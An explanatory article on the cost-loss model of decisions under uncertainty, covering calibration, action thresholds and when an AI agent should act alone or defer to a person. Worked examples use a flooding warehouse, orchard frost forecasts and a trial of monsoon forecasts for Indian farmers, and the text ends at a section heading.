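# When an AI system should act on its own forecasts and when it should defer

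## Forecasts, losses and the choice to act or defer

An AI system that can act on its own forecasts can take a precaution, do nothing, or defer, which means handing the decision to a person or another source of judgment (some papers say "escalate"). Suppose a software agent looks after a riverside warehouse and estimates a 30% chance that the river will flood the ground floor tonight. It can hire a crew to carry the stock upstairs, leave the stock where it is, or call the warehouse manager and let them decide. The best choice depends on the estimated chance of a flood, how far that estimate can be trusted, what the crew costs, what a flood would destroy, and what the manager knows. Meteorologists worked out the arithmetic for the first two options in the 1950s, and a small extension of it covers the third.

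### Calibration and discrimination

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. A single night cannot prove a 30% forecast of a flood right or wrong, because the river either floods or does not, but a long record can show whether the forecaster is calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, events given 5% happen about 5% of the time, and so on for every number the forecaster uses. Discrimination, the ability to tell risky cases from safe ones, is a separate quality.

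One can exist without the other. Suppose the river floods on 80 of 1,000 nights, so the base rate (how often the event happens overall) is 8%. Three forecasters cover the same nights.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Nights | Floods | Share of those nights with a flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 8% | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Careful | 30% | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Careful | 2.5% | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
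| Alarmist | 90% | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Alarmist | 20% | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but of little use, because a constant forecast of 8% cannot help the agent choose which nights to hire a crew. The alarmist identifies the same 200 dangerous nights as the careful forecaster but gives the wrong probabilities. This error is much easier to correct, because anyone who has the alarmist's record can read "90%" as 30% and "20%" as 2.5%. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration, but cannot improve a forecaster's ability to sort cases into groups with different outcomes. Correcting the base-rate forecaster's numbers therefore would not show which nights are dangerous.

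Real forecasters also differ in calibration and discrimination. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares four sets of day-ahead solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017. One measure it uses is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a flare, 0 for none), where lower is better. Stating the base rate every day would have scored 0.211. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were well calibrated but discriminated worst of the four, and scored 0.184. Forecasts from Trinity College Dublin discriminated better but were badly calibrated, and scored 0.193. After subtracting the part of each score that comes from miscalibration, Dublin's forecasts score better, at about 0.16 compared with 0.18 for the Korean forecasts. That correction relies on hindsight, so a user in 2016 would have gained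 somewhat less from it.

### The action threshold

In the cost-loss model, C is the cost of taking a precaution and L is the loss if the event happens without the precaution in place. For the warehouse, suppose C is 10 and L is 100.

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Move the stock | 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |

The crew costs 10 whether or not the water comes, and the model assumes that moving the stock saves all of it. Write p for the probability of a flood. Moving the stock costs C for certain. Doing nothing costs pL on average. So the precaution is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than C, or, dividing both sides by L, when

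p > C/L.

The cost-loss ratio, C/L, is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. In this problem it is also the action threshold, the probability of the event above which the precaution is cheaper on average. Here the crew costs 10 and a flood without the crew costs 100, so the threshold is 10%. At a 30% chance of flooding, doing nothing costs 30 on average, so the agent should hire the crew. At 5%, doing nothing costs 5 on average, so the agent should not hire the crew.

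*GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, traces the cost-loss model to papers by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Developers still use it to score new rainfall models, as in *MW-Nowcast* (2026). In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) apply it to a regional governor who must decide whether to evacuate a city ahead of a possible hurricane. The loss, L, then includes human suffering, and they accept that somebody has to put a number on that suffering.

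An agent that follows the rule will often take precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. If it hires the crew every time the forecast is 30%, then seven times out of ten the crew carries everything upstairs for nothing. The agent should accept these false alarms because the losses are asymmetric, meaning that one kind of error costs more than the other. Using the table's figures, a false alarm wastes 10. A miss, meaning a flood while the stock is still on the ground floor, costs 100, but someone who knew the future would still have paid 10 for the crew, so the error itself costs 90. A miss is therefore nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the precaution breaks even when a flood is one-ninth as likely as a dry night, which is a probability of 10%. "Act if it's more likely than not" is the right rule only when C is half of L, because only then do the two errors cost the same.

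Another way to handle asymmetric losses is to shade the forecast. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a World Meteorological Organization body, notes that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss is expensive, and gives fog at airports as an example. This may be the only way with a yes-or-no forecast, but it is a bad habit when the forecast is a probability. The airport can get the same protection by acting at a low threshold on an honest 15%, and an inflated number misleads every other user whose losses differ from the airport's (the frost case covers how much a forecast's value varies between users).

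The alarmist in the first table illustrates the damage. An agent that knows only the 8% base rate never hires the crew, because 8% is below its 10% threshold, and it loses 80 × 100 = 8,000 over the 1,000 nights. With the careful forecaster, it pays for 200 crews and suffers 20 floods, for a total loss of 2,000 + 2,000 = 4,000. The alarmist's forecasts of 90% and 20% are both above the threshold, so the agent hires a crew every night and spends 10,000. It would have done better without the forecast, even though the alarmist discriminates exactly as well as the careful forecaster.

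*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes what the agent did there as taking the forecast "at face value", because it compared the stated probability with C/L without checking the forecast's record. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that if a forecast is calibrated, acting as though its probabilities were correct is the best policy for anyone who sees only the forecast, whatever losses they face. The converse also holds, so for any uncalibrated forecast there is some decision in which this policy is not the best one. The theorem doesn't show that a calibrated forecast is a good one, since the base-rate forecaster is also perfectly calibrated.

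### The confidence threshold

Now let the agent ask. Write c for the cost of asking: the helper's time, the interruption, the delay. For the moment let L stand for the cost of a wrong action, whatever the action was, and let q be the probability that the agent's own choice is right. Assume that the helper always gives the right answer. Acting alone costs (1 − q)L on average, because the agent pays L only when it is wrong. Asking costs c every time. Acting alone is cheaper when (1 − q)L is less than c, which rearranges to

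q > 1 − c/L.

The confidence threshold is the probability of being right above which an agent does better to act alone than to ask. If the loss from a wrong action is four times the loss from asking, c, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. An agent that is 80% likely to be right expects to lose 0.2 × 4c = 0.8c by acting alone, which is less than c, so it should act. At 70% it expects to lose 1.2c, so it should ask. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that no other threshold does as well for a calibrated agent, and they test language models against the 75% threshold.

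People confuse the action threshold with the confidence threshold because each comes from a cost divided by a loss, and in the common case where the precaution is asking for review, they are the same rule. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes a system that has produced a possibly faulty answer and can release it or send it for human review. Under the cost-loss model, the system should send the answer for review when the probability of a fault is above c/L. With a 30% chance of a fault, review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss but not if it costs 40%. The same rule can be written as a confidence threshold. If c/L is 25%, the system should ask for review when the probability that its answer is right is below 75%.

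In the warehouse the precaution is a crew and asking is a phone call, and the two thresholds come apart.

| | Action threshold | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Probability it applies to | that the event will happen | that the agent's own choice is right |
| Formula | C/L | 1 − c/L |
| Above the threshold | take the precaution | act without asking |
| If L grows | falls | rises |

The last row is worth a moment. Higher stakes make the agent readier to protect and less ready to act alone.

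To choose among all three options, the agent needs both ideas. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle for such problems, which is to pick the option with the lowest expected cost. Say the phone call costs 5, and the manager, who has a reliable contact upstream, always knows whether the flood is coming. At a 30% chance of flooding, doing nothing costs 30 on average and hiring the crew costs 10. Ringing the manager costs 5, plus 10 for a crew on the three nights in ten when the answer is yes, for an average of 8, so the agent should ring. Leaving out the price of the call, the manager's knowledge lowers the expected cost from 10 to 3. That difference of 7 is the value of asking, and if the call cost more than 7, the agent should hire the crew without ringing.

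The same numbers give each action its own confidence threshold, because the loss from a wrong choice differs between them. Hiring a crew needlessly wastes 10, so the agent can hire one without asking if it is more than 1 − 5/10 = 50% sure of a flood. Wrongly doing nothing costs the extra 90 worked out above, so the agent should do nothing without asking only if it is more than 1 − 5/90, or about 94%, sure of a dry night. Between roughly a 6% and a 50% chance of flooding, it should ring. When both errors carry the same loss, the band for asking is symmetrical around 50%. Chow published this rule for pattern classifiers in 1970, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates it. If the loss from abstaining is a fifth of the loss from an error, the classifier should answer yes above 80%, no below 20%, and abstain in between. In the flood example, the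 band shifts towards low probabilities because missing a flood is worse than hiring a crew needlessly. An instruction to "ask when unsure" would miss this, since an agent that is 90% sure of a dry night seems confident but should still ring.

### What the two rules take for granted

Both formulas require the losses as inputs. If the stock on the ground floor were worth 25 instead of 100, the action threshold would be 40% and a 30% forecast would no longer justify the crew. The forecaster may not know which figure is right. Often only the owner of the stock knows, and sometimes nobody has worked it out.

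A confidence threshold also requires calibrated probabilities. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show how a steady bias affects it. If the threshold is 75%, an agent that overstates its chance of being right by ten percentage points will act alone when its true chance is only 65%. Its expected loss is then 1.4c, whereas deferring would have given the right answer at a loss of c.

The least realistic assumption in the derivation is that the helper is infallible. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, drop it for a robot that has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. They assign a loss of 10 to a wrong repair and 3 to a question, so with a perfect helper the robot should act alone when it is more than 70% confident in its diagnosis. They then assume that the person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer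 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. The threshold drops to about 59%, because worse help makes it sensible to act on weaker evidence. If the loss from asking rises from 3 to 6, the threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, propose estimating the chance that help would materially improve the result, which depends on both the agent and the helper. An agent can be very unsure and still have no reason to ask if the helper is likely to make the same mistake.

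Helpers also take time to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who oversees several agents, is free only now and then, and answers at most one question at a time. The simple rule fails here even though answers are still assumed to be correct. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, because it can do that work while it waits. Each question also delays the others in the queue, so no ranking that looks at each agent separately can be optimal. In effect, c is no longer a fixed number but depends on the other agents' questions.

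Finally, the agent and the people it works for have to agree on what counts as a right answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define it as the answer the person would prefer, which is reasonable for a loan decision with a record to check against. But if the agent does not know whether the warehouse owner would rather save the stock or keep the loading bay clear for the morning, a better flood forecast will not help it choose.

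The frost and monsoon cases test the assumption that losses are known. The coffee growers' response to false alarms, the experiments on language models and the contest between AI forecasters and markets test what happens when probabilities are wrong or people stop trusting them. The scheduling assistant can disrupt its helper by asking at the wrong moment, while the helpers in the coding agent and clinic cases miss things. The last case drops the assumption of an agreed goal and considers an AI system that is unsure what people want.

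## What a frost forecast is worth to an orchard owner

On a clear, still night in spring, the owner of an apple orchard may have to choose between paying to warm the trees and risking the year's crop. The usual tools are heaters, sprinklers and wind machines, which are large fans that pull warmer air down from above the trees. Good Fruit Grower's *The frost fight* puts the fuel and labour for one tractor-drawn heater at $54 an acre per night. Growers in the Yakima Valley of Washington State have had a special frost forecast since 1922, apart from a gap of about a decade that began in the Depression. Oswald, Holcomb and colleagues explain in *WA State Fruit Frost Forecast Service History* that the forecast is meant to save growers money by helping them avoid both crop losses and needless heating.

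The forecaster knows more than the grower about how cold the night will be, but not about what the cold would cost, which depends partly on how developed the buds are. According to Rutgers Cooperative Extension's *Orchard Frost Protection*, a temperature of 24°F (about −4°C) can destroy up to 90% of an apple crop at the "first pink" stage but only 10% at the earlier "green tip" stage. Suppose a full crop is worth $5,000 an acre and the $54 heater would prevent the whole loss. The action threshold is then 54/500, or about 11%, at green tip and 54/4,500, or 1.2%, at first pink. A 5% chance of such a night therefore justifies the heater at first pink but not at green tip.

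Meteorologists compared the cost of precautions with the losses they prevent long before anyone issued probability forecasts to the public. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, finds the idea in two 1922 papers on yes-or-no warnings, one by Ångström and one by Bilham. Thompson proposed the modern cost-loss problem in 1950. That same year, Gringorten reached an equivalent model and used it to argue that forecasters should supply probabilities and leave the decision to someone else. Allan Murphy compared the value of base rates, yes-or-no forecasts and probability forecasts in 1977, and in the 1980s he and Richard Katz applied the analysis to the Yakima orchards.

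### Relative economic value

A forecast is only worth something to a grower if it leads to better decisions than the grower would have made without it. Relative economic value, V, measures the improvement on a scale set by a perfect forecast:

V = (expense using the base rate − expense using the forecast) / (expense using the base rate − expense with perfect forecasts).

A grower who knows only how often frost occurs will protect the trees either every night or never, whichever is cheaper. A grower with perfect forecasts would protect them only on frosty nights, which saves money. V is the fraction of that saving that a given forecast achieves. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that saves nothing, and negative for one the grower would have done better to ignore.

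A hypothetical valley has frost on 20 nights in every 100, and a forecast service there issues either a plain warning or no warning. Its hit rate (the share of frosty nights with a warning) is 0.9, and its false-alarm rate (the share of frost-free nights with a warning) is 0.2. Over 100 nights it gives 18 correct warnings and 16 false alarms, and misses 2 frosts. Two growers would each lose 100 units of money in an unprotected frost, but protection costs one of them 10 units a night and the other 60.

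| Average expense per night | C = 10 | C = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 10 (always protect) | 20 (never protect) |
| Following the warnings | 5.4 | 22.4 |
| Perfect forecasts | 2 | 12 |
| V | 0.58 | −0.3 |

Both growers pay for protection on 34 nights and lose 100 on each of the two missed frosts. The first grower's bill is 340 + 200 = 540, or 5.4 a night, well below the 10 a night that protecting every night would cost. The same warnings leave the second grower worse off, with a bill of 2,040 + 200 = 2,240, or 22.4 a night, when doing nothing all season would have cost 20.

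In this valley, frost follows 18 of the 34 warnings, so the chance of frost is 53% after a warning and 3% (2 in 66) without one. Someone with a threshold of 60% should therefore not act on a warning. The warnings are useful only to growers whose cost-loss ratios lie between 3% and 53%. They are most useful at a ratio of 20%, the base rate, where V reaches 0.7. This maximum equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, a general result that Richardson gives in *Predictability and economic value*.

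Real orchards are near the bottom of that range. Richardson cites Murphy's 1977 estimate that orchardists have cost-loss ratios of 0.02 to 0.05. In the valley above, a grower with a ratio of 0.05 would get a V of about 0.3 from the warnings, but a grower with a ratio of 0.02 would get about −0.4. For the second grower, protection costs so little compared with the crop that even a 3% chance of frost justifies it, so this grower should protect the trees every night and ignore the service.

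### Why probabilities serve more growers

A forecaster who issues a yes-or-no warning has to decide how likely frost must be before saying yes. That cut-off is in effect somebody's cost-loss ratio, and it will be wrong for anyone whose ratio is different. Wilks illustrates this with an invented, calibrated record in which the forecast probabilities run from 0% to 100% in steps of ten and bad weather comes on 30% of occasions. Applied to the same two growers, it gives these average expenses:

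| How the grower uses the forecasts | C = 10 | C = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 10 | 30 |
| Acts on a warning issued at 30% or more | 8.1 | 30.6 |
| Acts on a warning issued at 50% or more | 11.8 | 26.8 |
| Sees the probability and acts above C/L | 7.1 | 26.2 |

The 30% cut-off leaves the second grower slightly worse off than having no forecast, and the 50% cut-off does the same to the first. The forecaster cannot fix this by choosing a better cut-off, because, as Thompson showed in 1952, any imperfect yes-or-no forecast has negative value for some users. Both growers do better when given the probabilities than under either warning, although the forecaster's knowledge of the weather is the same in every row. *Weather Information and Economic Decisions* (Nelson and Winter, 1960) suggested that better communication could make forecasts more valuable without any gain in skill.

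Richardson tested this on real forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre produces an ensemble forecast by running its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs in which an event occurs gives its probability. Richardson compared the ensemble with a single run in forecasting, five days ahead, whether more than 1 mm of precipitation would fall in a day. The forecasts covered the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. The single run gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing from it. The ensemble did better at every ratio and had positive value for a much wider range of users.

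Some of that advantage comes from having probabilities, which a forecaster can also attach to a single run by using the model's past errors. Palmer and Richardson report that this helps, but that the ensemble is still better several days ahead. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) compares an American 14-run ensemble with single forecasts, including one from a more detailed version of the model, in predicting upper-air pressure patterns. Five days ahead, the ensemble was better for virtually everyone. One day ahead, the range that matters to a grower deciding whether to light heaters tonight, it was better for most users but not for those with ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5.

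Orchardists also need to distinguish a 1% chance of frost from a 5% chance, which small ensembles do badly. With 14 runs, the smallest probability above zero is one in 14, or about 7% before any correction. Zhu and colleagues found that their ensemble had slightly negative value at very low cost-loss ratios for this reason. In an idealised study of an event with a 1% base rate, Richardson found that users with low ratios could keep gaining as the ensemble grew to several hundred runs.

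An overall accuracy score can hide how much a forecast is worth to particular users. For heavy rain, which occurred about 2% of the time, the European ensemble's Brier skill score (its improvement in Brier score over always stating the base rate) was only 0.06. Yet the users who benefited most got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts. The Brier skill score reflects the average benefit to hypothetical users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The real ratios that Richardson collected are nearly all low, at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Anyone who chose forecasts by the Brier skill score alone could reject one that growers would pay for.

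### What miscalibration does to value

Suppose the valley's frost service publishes the probabilities behind its warnings, 53% and 3%, instead of the warnings themselves. The grower with C = 60 never sees a probability above 60%, so he leaves the heaters off all season and gets a V of 0 instead of −0.3. The grower with C = 10 still acts on 53% and not on 3%, and keeps a V of 0.58.

If the service exaggerates and publishes 70% when the true probability is 53%, the second grower starts heating again and V returns to −0.3, but the first grower's decisions do not change. If it publishes 12% when the true probability is 3%, the first grower heats every night and V drops from 0.58 to 0, while the second grower is unaffected. A wrong probability costs a user money only when the user's threshold lies between the published and true probabilities. Small errors near zero therefore matter a great deal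 to orchard owners but may not affect a crew gritting winter roads, whose ratio is 0.125.

A forecaster can use past results to correct such errors, as with the alarmist's flood forecasts. Zhu and colleagues corrected their April to June 1999 forecasts using the record from that February, as a working service would have to. CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, a guide from an Australian research centre, warns that users may get less than the calculated value if conditions change or the record is short.

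A forecast that is well calibrated for a weather station can still be wrong for a nearby orchard. *Frost Forecasting and Monitoring*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes how American growers corrected forecasts themselves. A grower with trees in a low spot, where cold air settles, might subtract half a degree Celsius from the forecast for the nearest station.

### Decisions linked across nights

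In an orchard, one night affects the next, most obviously because frost can destroy a crop only once. The C/L rule leaves out this link between nights. Wilks sets out the simplest case, a crop that may die on either of two nights, and the same reasoning covers a whole season.

Let M be what the grower expects to spend or lose over the rest of the season if the crop survives tonight. Protecting the trees tonight costs C + M on average. Leaving them alone costs L with probability p, and M with probability 1 − p, because nobody heats a dead crop. Protection is cheaper when

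p > C/(L − M).

With C = 10, L = 100 and M = 30, the threshold is 10/70, or about 14%. Early in spring, the crop is worth less to the grower than its harvest price because the grower still has to pay to keep it alive until then. On the last night of the season, M is zero and the threshold returns to 10%.

To know M, the grower must know what to do on all the later nights. The grower therefore decides what to do on the last night first, uses that answer to decide what to do the night before, and works back to the present. The calculation must track the orchard's condition each night, such as how much of the crop is left and how developed the buds are. These details can move the threshold in the opposite direction. Fruit trees carry more blossom than they need, so a single frost in full bloom may do little damage, but it kills the spare blossom, and the next frost then costs the grower more.

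Katz, Murphy and Winkler built a model of this kind for the Yakima Valley in 1982, with a separate curve relating temperature to crop damage for each stage of growth. According to FAO's summary, they compared three levels of information: the climate record alone, which had a typical error of 3.6°C in predicting the night's lowest temperature; the National Weather Service forecasts of the 1970s, with an error of about 2.1°C; and perfect forecasts.

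| | Apples | Pears | Peaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value of production, $ per hectare | 5,802 | 4,586 | 3,064 |
| Gain from 1970s forecasts, % of production | 34 | 27 | 22 |
| Gain from perfect forecasts, % of production | 52 | 42 | 45 |
| V of the 1970s forecasts | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

The last row is the first gain divided by the second. For apples, the forecasts were worth almost $2,000 a hectare to a grower who followed the model's recommendations for using them.

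Baquet, Halter and Conklin (1976) had simulated the choice differently in *The Value of Frost Forecasting* and found a similar proportion. They valued the Weather Service's forecasts at $5.39 per acre per day, averaged over the season, and perfect forecasts at $8.57, so the real ones were worth 63% as much. For growers who cared only about average profit, the real forecasts were worth $4.73. A grower who fears a ruinous year will pay for more protection than the C/L rule calls for, and Richardson thinks most users are probably like that.

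They put the forecast's value to a "completely ignorant" grower at $191.39 per acre per day, about 35 times the $5.39 it was worth to the others. The difference comes from what the growers knew beforehand, so any claim about what a forecast is worth depends on that starting point. Oswald and colleagues cite a 1977 Oregon State University estimate of $337.50 per acre per season, drawn from eight pear growers over 15 seasons. That equals about nine weeks at $5.39 a day.

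A forecast's value does not always rise in proportion to its quality. In *Quality/value relationships for imperfect weather forecasts in a prototype multistage decision‐making model*, Katz and Murphy (1990) analysed a simplified frost problem in which the season never ends. Forecasts were worth nothing until their quality passed a threshold, and from there each improvement was worth more than the last. A poor forecast has no value if it never changes the grower's decision about whether to protect the crop. In the 1982 apple figures, by contrast, forecasts that had removed about two-fifths of the error already delivered 65% of the value. The model behind those figures is closer to a real orchard because it includes a full range of temperatures and a season that ends.

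### How growers decide

Stewart, Katz and Murphy (1984), in *Value of Weather Information*, collected data on how individual growers in the valley decided whether to protect their trees. The growers used the evening forecast, but they also watched the temperature and the dew point (the temperature at which moisture starts to condense, which slows further cooling), and they kept reconsidering the decision through the night. The 1982 model had assumed that they read the forecast, committed themselves early in the night and could not change their minds.

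The grower often does not have to choose when the forecast arrives, and later readings can be very informative. FAO gives an example from California's citrus country where a simple formula based only on the air temperature two hours after sunset matches the morning's low to within about 0.65°C. That figure makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because it comes from the same ten nights used to fit it, but a grower who can wait for such readings needs the evening forecast less. The 1982 estimates probably overstate the forecast's value for that reason. Stewart and colleagues began revising the model to allow for what growers actually do.

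Waiting also has risks. Conner Duim, a Yakima Valley grower, told the trade magazine Good Fruit Grower that when the frost alarm went off at the house, his father needed an hour to start all the wind machines. A grower in that position has to act on a prediction of the temperature an hour ahead.

There is less evidence that people weigh the costs as the formula requires. Morss, Lazo and Demuth, in *Understanding the Use of Forecast Uncertainty Information in Decision Making*, asked members of the American public to imagine that they were fruit growers with $100,000 at stake. About half were told that protection cost $10,000 and the rest $20,000, so their thresholds should have been 10% and 20%. The roughly 600 people in the analysis responded to the forecast, but doubling the cost made little difference to how often they chose protection. They had no real money at stake and each saw only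 one price, so real growers, who have fuel bills to pay, may well do better. But in the model in *What is the true value of forecasts?*, users who learn by trial and error how far to rely on a forecast get less value from it than the standard calculation predicts. The shortfall is largest for users with middling cost-loss ratios.

A thermometer now starts Duim's wind machines automatically when the temperature drops towards the level that damages buds. His father had to decide when to start them himself. Washington State University is training a machine-learning model on a century of local records to improve the nightly forecast, which Duim still reads to know whether the equipment has to be ready and whether he can sleep. On cold nights he listens for the machines, then gets up and drives around the orchard to check that they are all running.

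## Why India's monsoon forecasts leave the choice to farmers

In 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers. It gave them the probability that the rains would start in each of the coming weeks and left them to decide what to do. A forecaster in India knows much less about what is at stake for each small farmer than a frost forecaster can learn about an orchard by looking up the price of heater fuel and the value of an apple crop. A small farmer's losses depend on whether the farm has a well, how much the family has saved, whether anyone in the household earns a wage and what seed is already in the store.

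### What depends on the date

Telangana, a state of 35 million people in southern India, gets about 80% of its yearly rain during the monsoon. The rains usually start in the first half of June, but the start date has a standard deviation of about 20 days. Farmers must decide how much land to cultivate, which crops to grow and how much to spend on fertiliser and labour before they know what the year's monsoon will be like. An early monsoon means a long growing season, which suits cotton and other cash crops. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, estimate from Indian district records that a monsoon three weeks late lowers rice yields by 2 to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6%, even if the total rainfall is the same.

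The first rain can also mislead farmers, because a few wet days are sometimes followed by a long dry spell that kills the seedlings. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines onset strictly, as the first day of a five-day wet spell with at least the rainfall typical of such spells in that place, provided that no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. A wet spell that is followed by such a dry spell is a false onset, and a farmer cannot tell it from a true one while the rain is falling. The farmer has to choose between risking the seed by planting and losing part of the season by waiting.

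### A trial in 250 villages

Burlig and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2022 to find out what farmers do with a good forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. They chose 250 Telangana villages with little irrigation and randomly assigned 100 to get the forecast, 50 to get an offer of insurance against a late monsoon and 100 to get nothing. About 1,200 households took part.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany issues the forecast about 40 days before the rains. ICRISAT, a crop research institute that local farmers know well, delivered it in person. The forecast put the start of the monsoon between 11 and 19 June, with a dry spell afterwards and continuous rain from the end of the month. Farmers also heard that the method had been within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years, but the message included no advice on what to plant.

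Farmers showed when they expected the monsoon to arrive by spreading ten beans over a calendar of two-week periods, before the forecast and again about two weeks later. Their first guesses were about right on average but varied widely. The more optimistic and more pessimistic farmers differed by about two and a half weeks, according to the International Growth Centre's plain-language summary, *How can better monsoon forecasts help farmers in India to adapt*. In villages that received the forecast, expectations were 26% closer to the true date than in villages that didn't, with an average error of about seven days instead of ten.

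The rains came in the forecast window, close to the usual date. The forecast was therefore bad news for farmers who had expected an early monsoon and good news for those who had expected a late one. The table compares each third of the forecast group with farmers in the control villages who had similar expectations. Standard errors are in brackets, and an effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

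| Effect of the forecast | Had expected early rain | Had expected average rain | Had expected late rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated, hectares | −0.48 (0.16) | −0.07 (0.15) | +0.44 (0.23) |
| Spending on the farm, $ | −130 (161) | −57 (124) | +442 (185) |
| Investment index, standard deviations | −0.08 (0.07) | +0.03 (0.06) | +0.31 (0.09) |
| Farm profit, $ | −401 (236) | −119 (194) | −65 (344) |
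| Farm profit without flood losses, $ | −341 (427) | −96 (253) | +498 (518) |

The pessimists responded most clearly. Compared with similar farmers who didn't receive the forecast, they spent 31% more, were 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop, and scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an investment index that combines land, cash crops and spending. The optimists clearly reduced their land, by 22%, but the estimated fall in their overall investment is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two groups is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Burlig and colleagues had planned to compare two groups but switched to three after finding that about 40% of farmers had expected roughly what was forecast. An analysis that doesn't group the farmers gives similar results.

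The forecast changed average investment by only 0.04 standard deviations, because some farmers' increases cancelled out other farmers' cuts. A ministry that looked only at the average would have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast. A general instruction to invest more, or to invest less, would not have suited both groups.

The effect on profits is much less clear. Farmers who cultivated less land would be expected to earn less, but the pessimists invested more and earned no more. Floods hit the area in July, and more than half of the farmers reported crop losses. Among farmers who reported no losses, the pessimists' harvest rose by 57% and their profits by about $500, but the profit increase could be due to chance. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it covers less than half the sample. In an earlier version of the paper, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*,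 Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) instead added the value of the lost crops back to profits. With this adjustment, profits fell by 17% among the optimists and rose by 9% among the pessimists, but these estimates were also imprecise.

The trial measured effects on household welfare across all the farmers together, since accurate information should help optimists and pessimists alike. Food consumption rose by 7%, or $0.87 per person per month. This increase is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.040), but not after correcting for the number of outcomes tested (q = 0.249). An index of food, other spending, assets, livestock and savings rose by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.048). The trial is therefore strong evidence that farmers' responses to a forecast depend on what they believed before it, but weaker evidence that they ended the year better off.

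Some accounts of the trial make the second claim sound firmer than it is. *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a World Bank study that credits AI forecasts with saving Telangana farmers up to $560. IGC's summary gives the same figure, but it comes from an older analysis and applies only to the optimists. The 2025 paper estimates that net savings rose by $184 across all farmers, a gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.206). The Potsdam forecast also came from a statistical method published in 2016, not from one of the new AI weather models.

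The insurance villages help to separate the two halves of the cost-loss rule, because a forecast changes the farmer's probability of a late monsoon while insurance reduces only the loss. Insured farmers who had expected early rain raised their investment by 0.24 standard deviations. Insurance made it safer for these optimists to act on a mistaken belief. The forecast corrected that belief and led farmers with the same expectations to cultivate less land. Pessimists did not respond to insurance.

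### What farmers would pay, and what they already had

Before receiving the forecast, each farmer named the most they would pay for it. The surveyor then revealed a price drawn at random, and the farmer bought at that price if it was no higher than the bid. Since the bid did not affect the price, farmers had no reason to bid less than they were willing to pay. The average bid was $1.08. Farmers bid only slightly more, $1.29 on average, for insurance that paid up to $190 if the monsoon was a month late.

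For a family of five, $1.08 is about a quarter of the estimated gain in food consumption in a single month. Burlig and colleagues warn that the bids may be too low, because a farmer could hope to hear the forecast free from a neighbour. It was also an unfamiliar product, and farmers trusted it considerably more at the end of the season, after it had proved right. (The coffee growers in the next case had to deal with forecasts that proved wrong.)

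The low bids may also reflect farmers' experience with official forecasts. Burlig and colleagues describe a 2019 study of the India Meteorological Department's long-range forecast of how much rain the monsoon will bring. The economists Mark Rosenzweig and Christopher Udry compared the same farmers' behaviour over several years and found that the forecast had remarkably little accuracy and was uncorrelated with rainfall in much of the country. They argued that an accurate long-range forecast could be worth tens of billions of rupees. The forecast in the Telangana trial was accurate, at least locally, but it predicted the date of the rains rather than the amount.

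The department also forecasts the date the monsoon will reach Kerala, at India's southern tip. In 2026 it predicted 26 May, five days ahead of the usual date, according to Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*. Deccan Chronicle complained in an editorial, *Monsoon* (2026), that the rains came about five days after the end of the forecast's four-day margin of error. But even a perfect Kerala forecast would have been of little use to a farmer in Telangana, because the monsoon's arrival date in Kerala has almost no correlation with its arrival date elsewhere in India. The department's other headline forecast that season gave a 60% chance of deficient rainfall, according to Sangomla (2026), in *Monsoon 2026 has arrived*. That forecast does give a probability, but it covers the whole season's rain, so it does not help anyone choose a week to sow.

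### Why a probability beats an instruction

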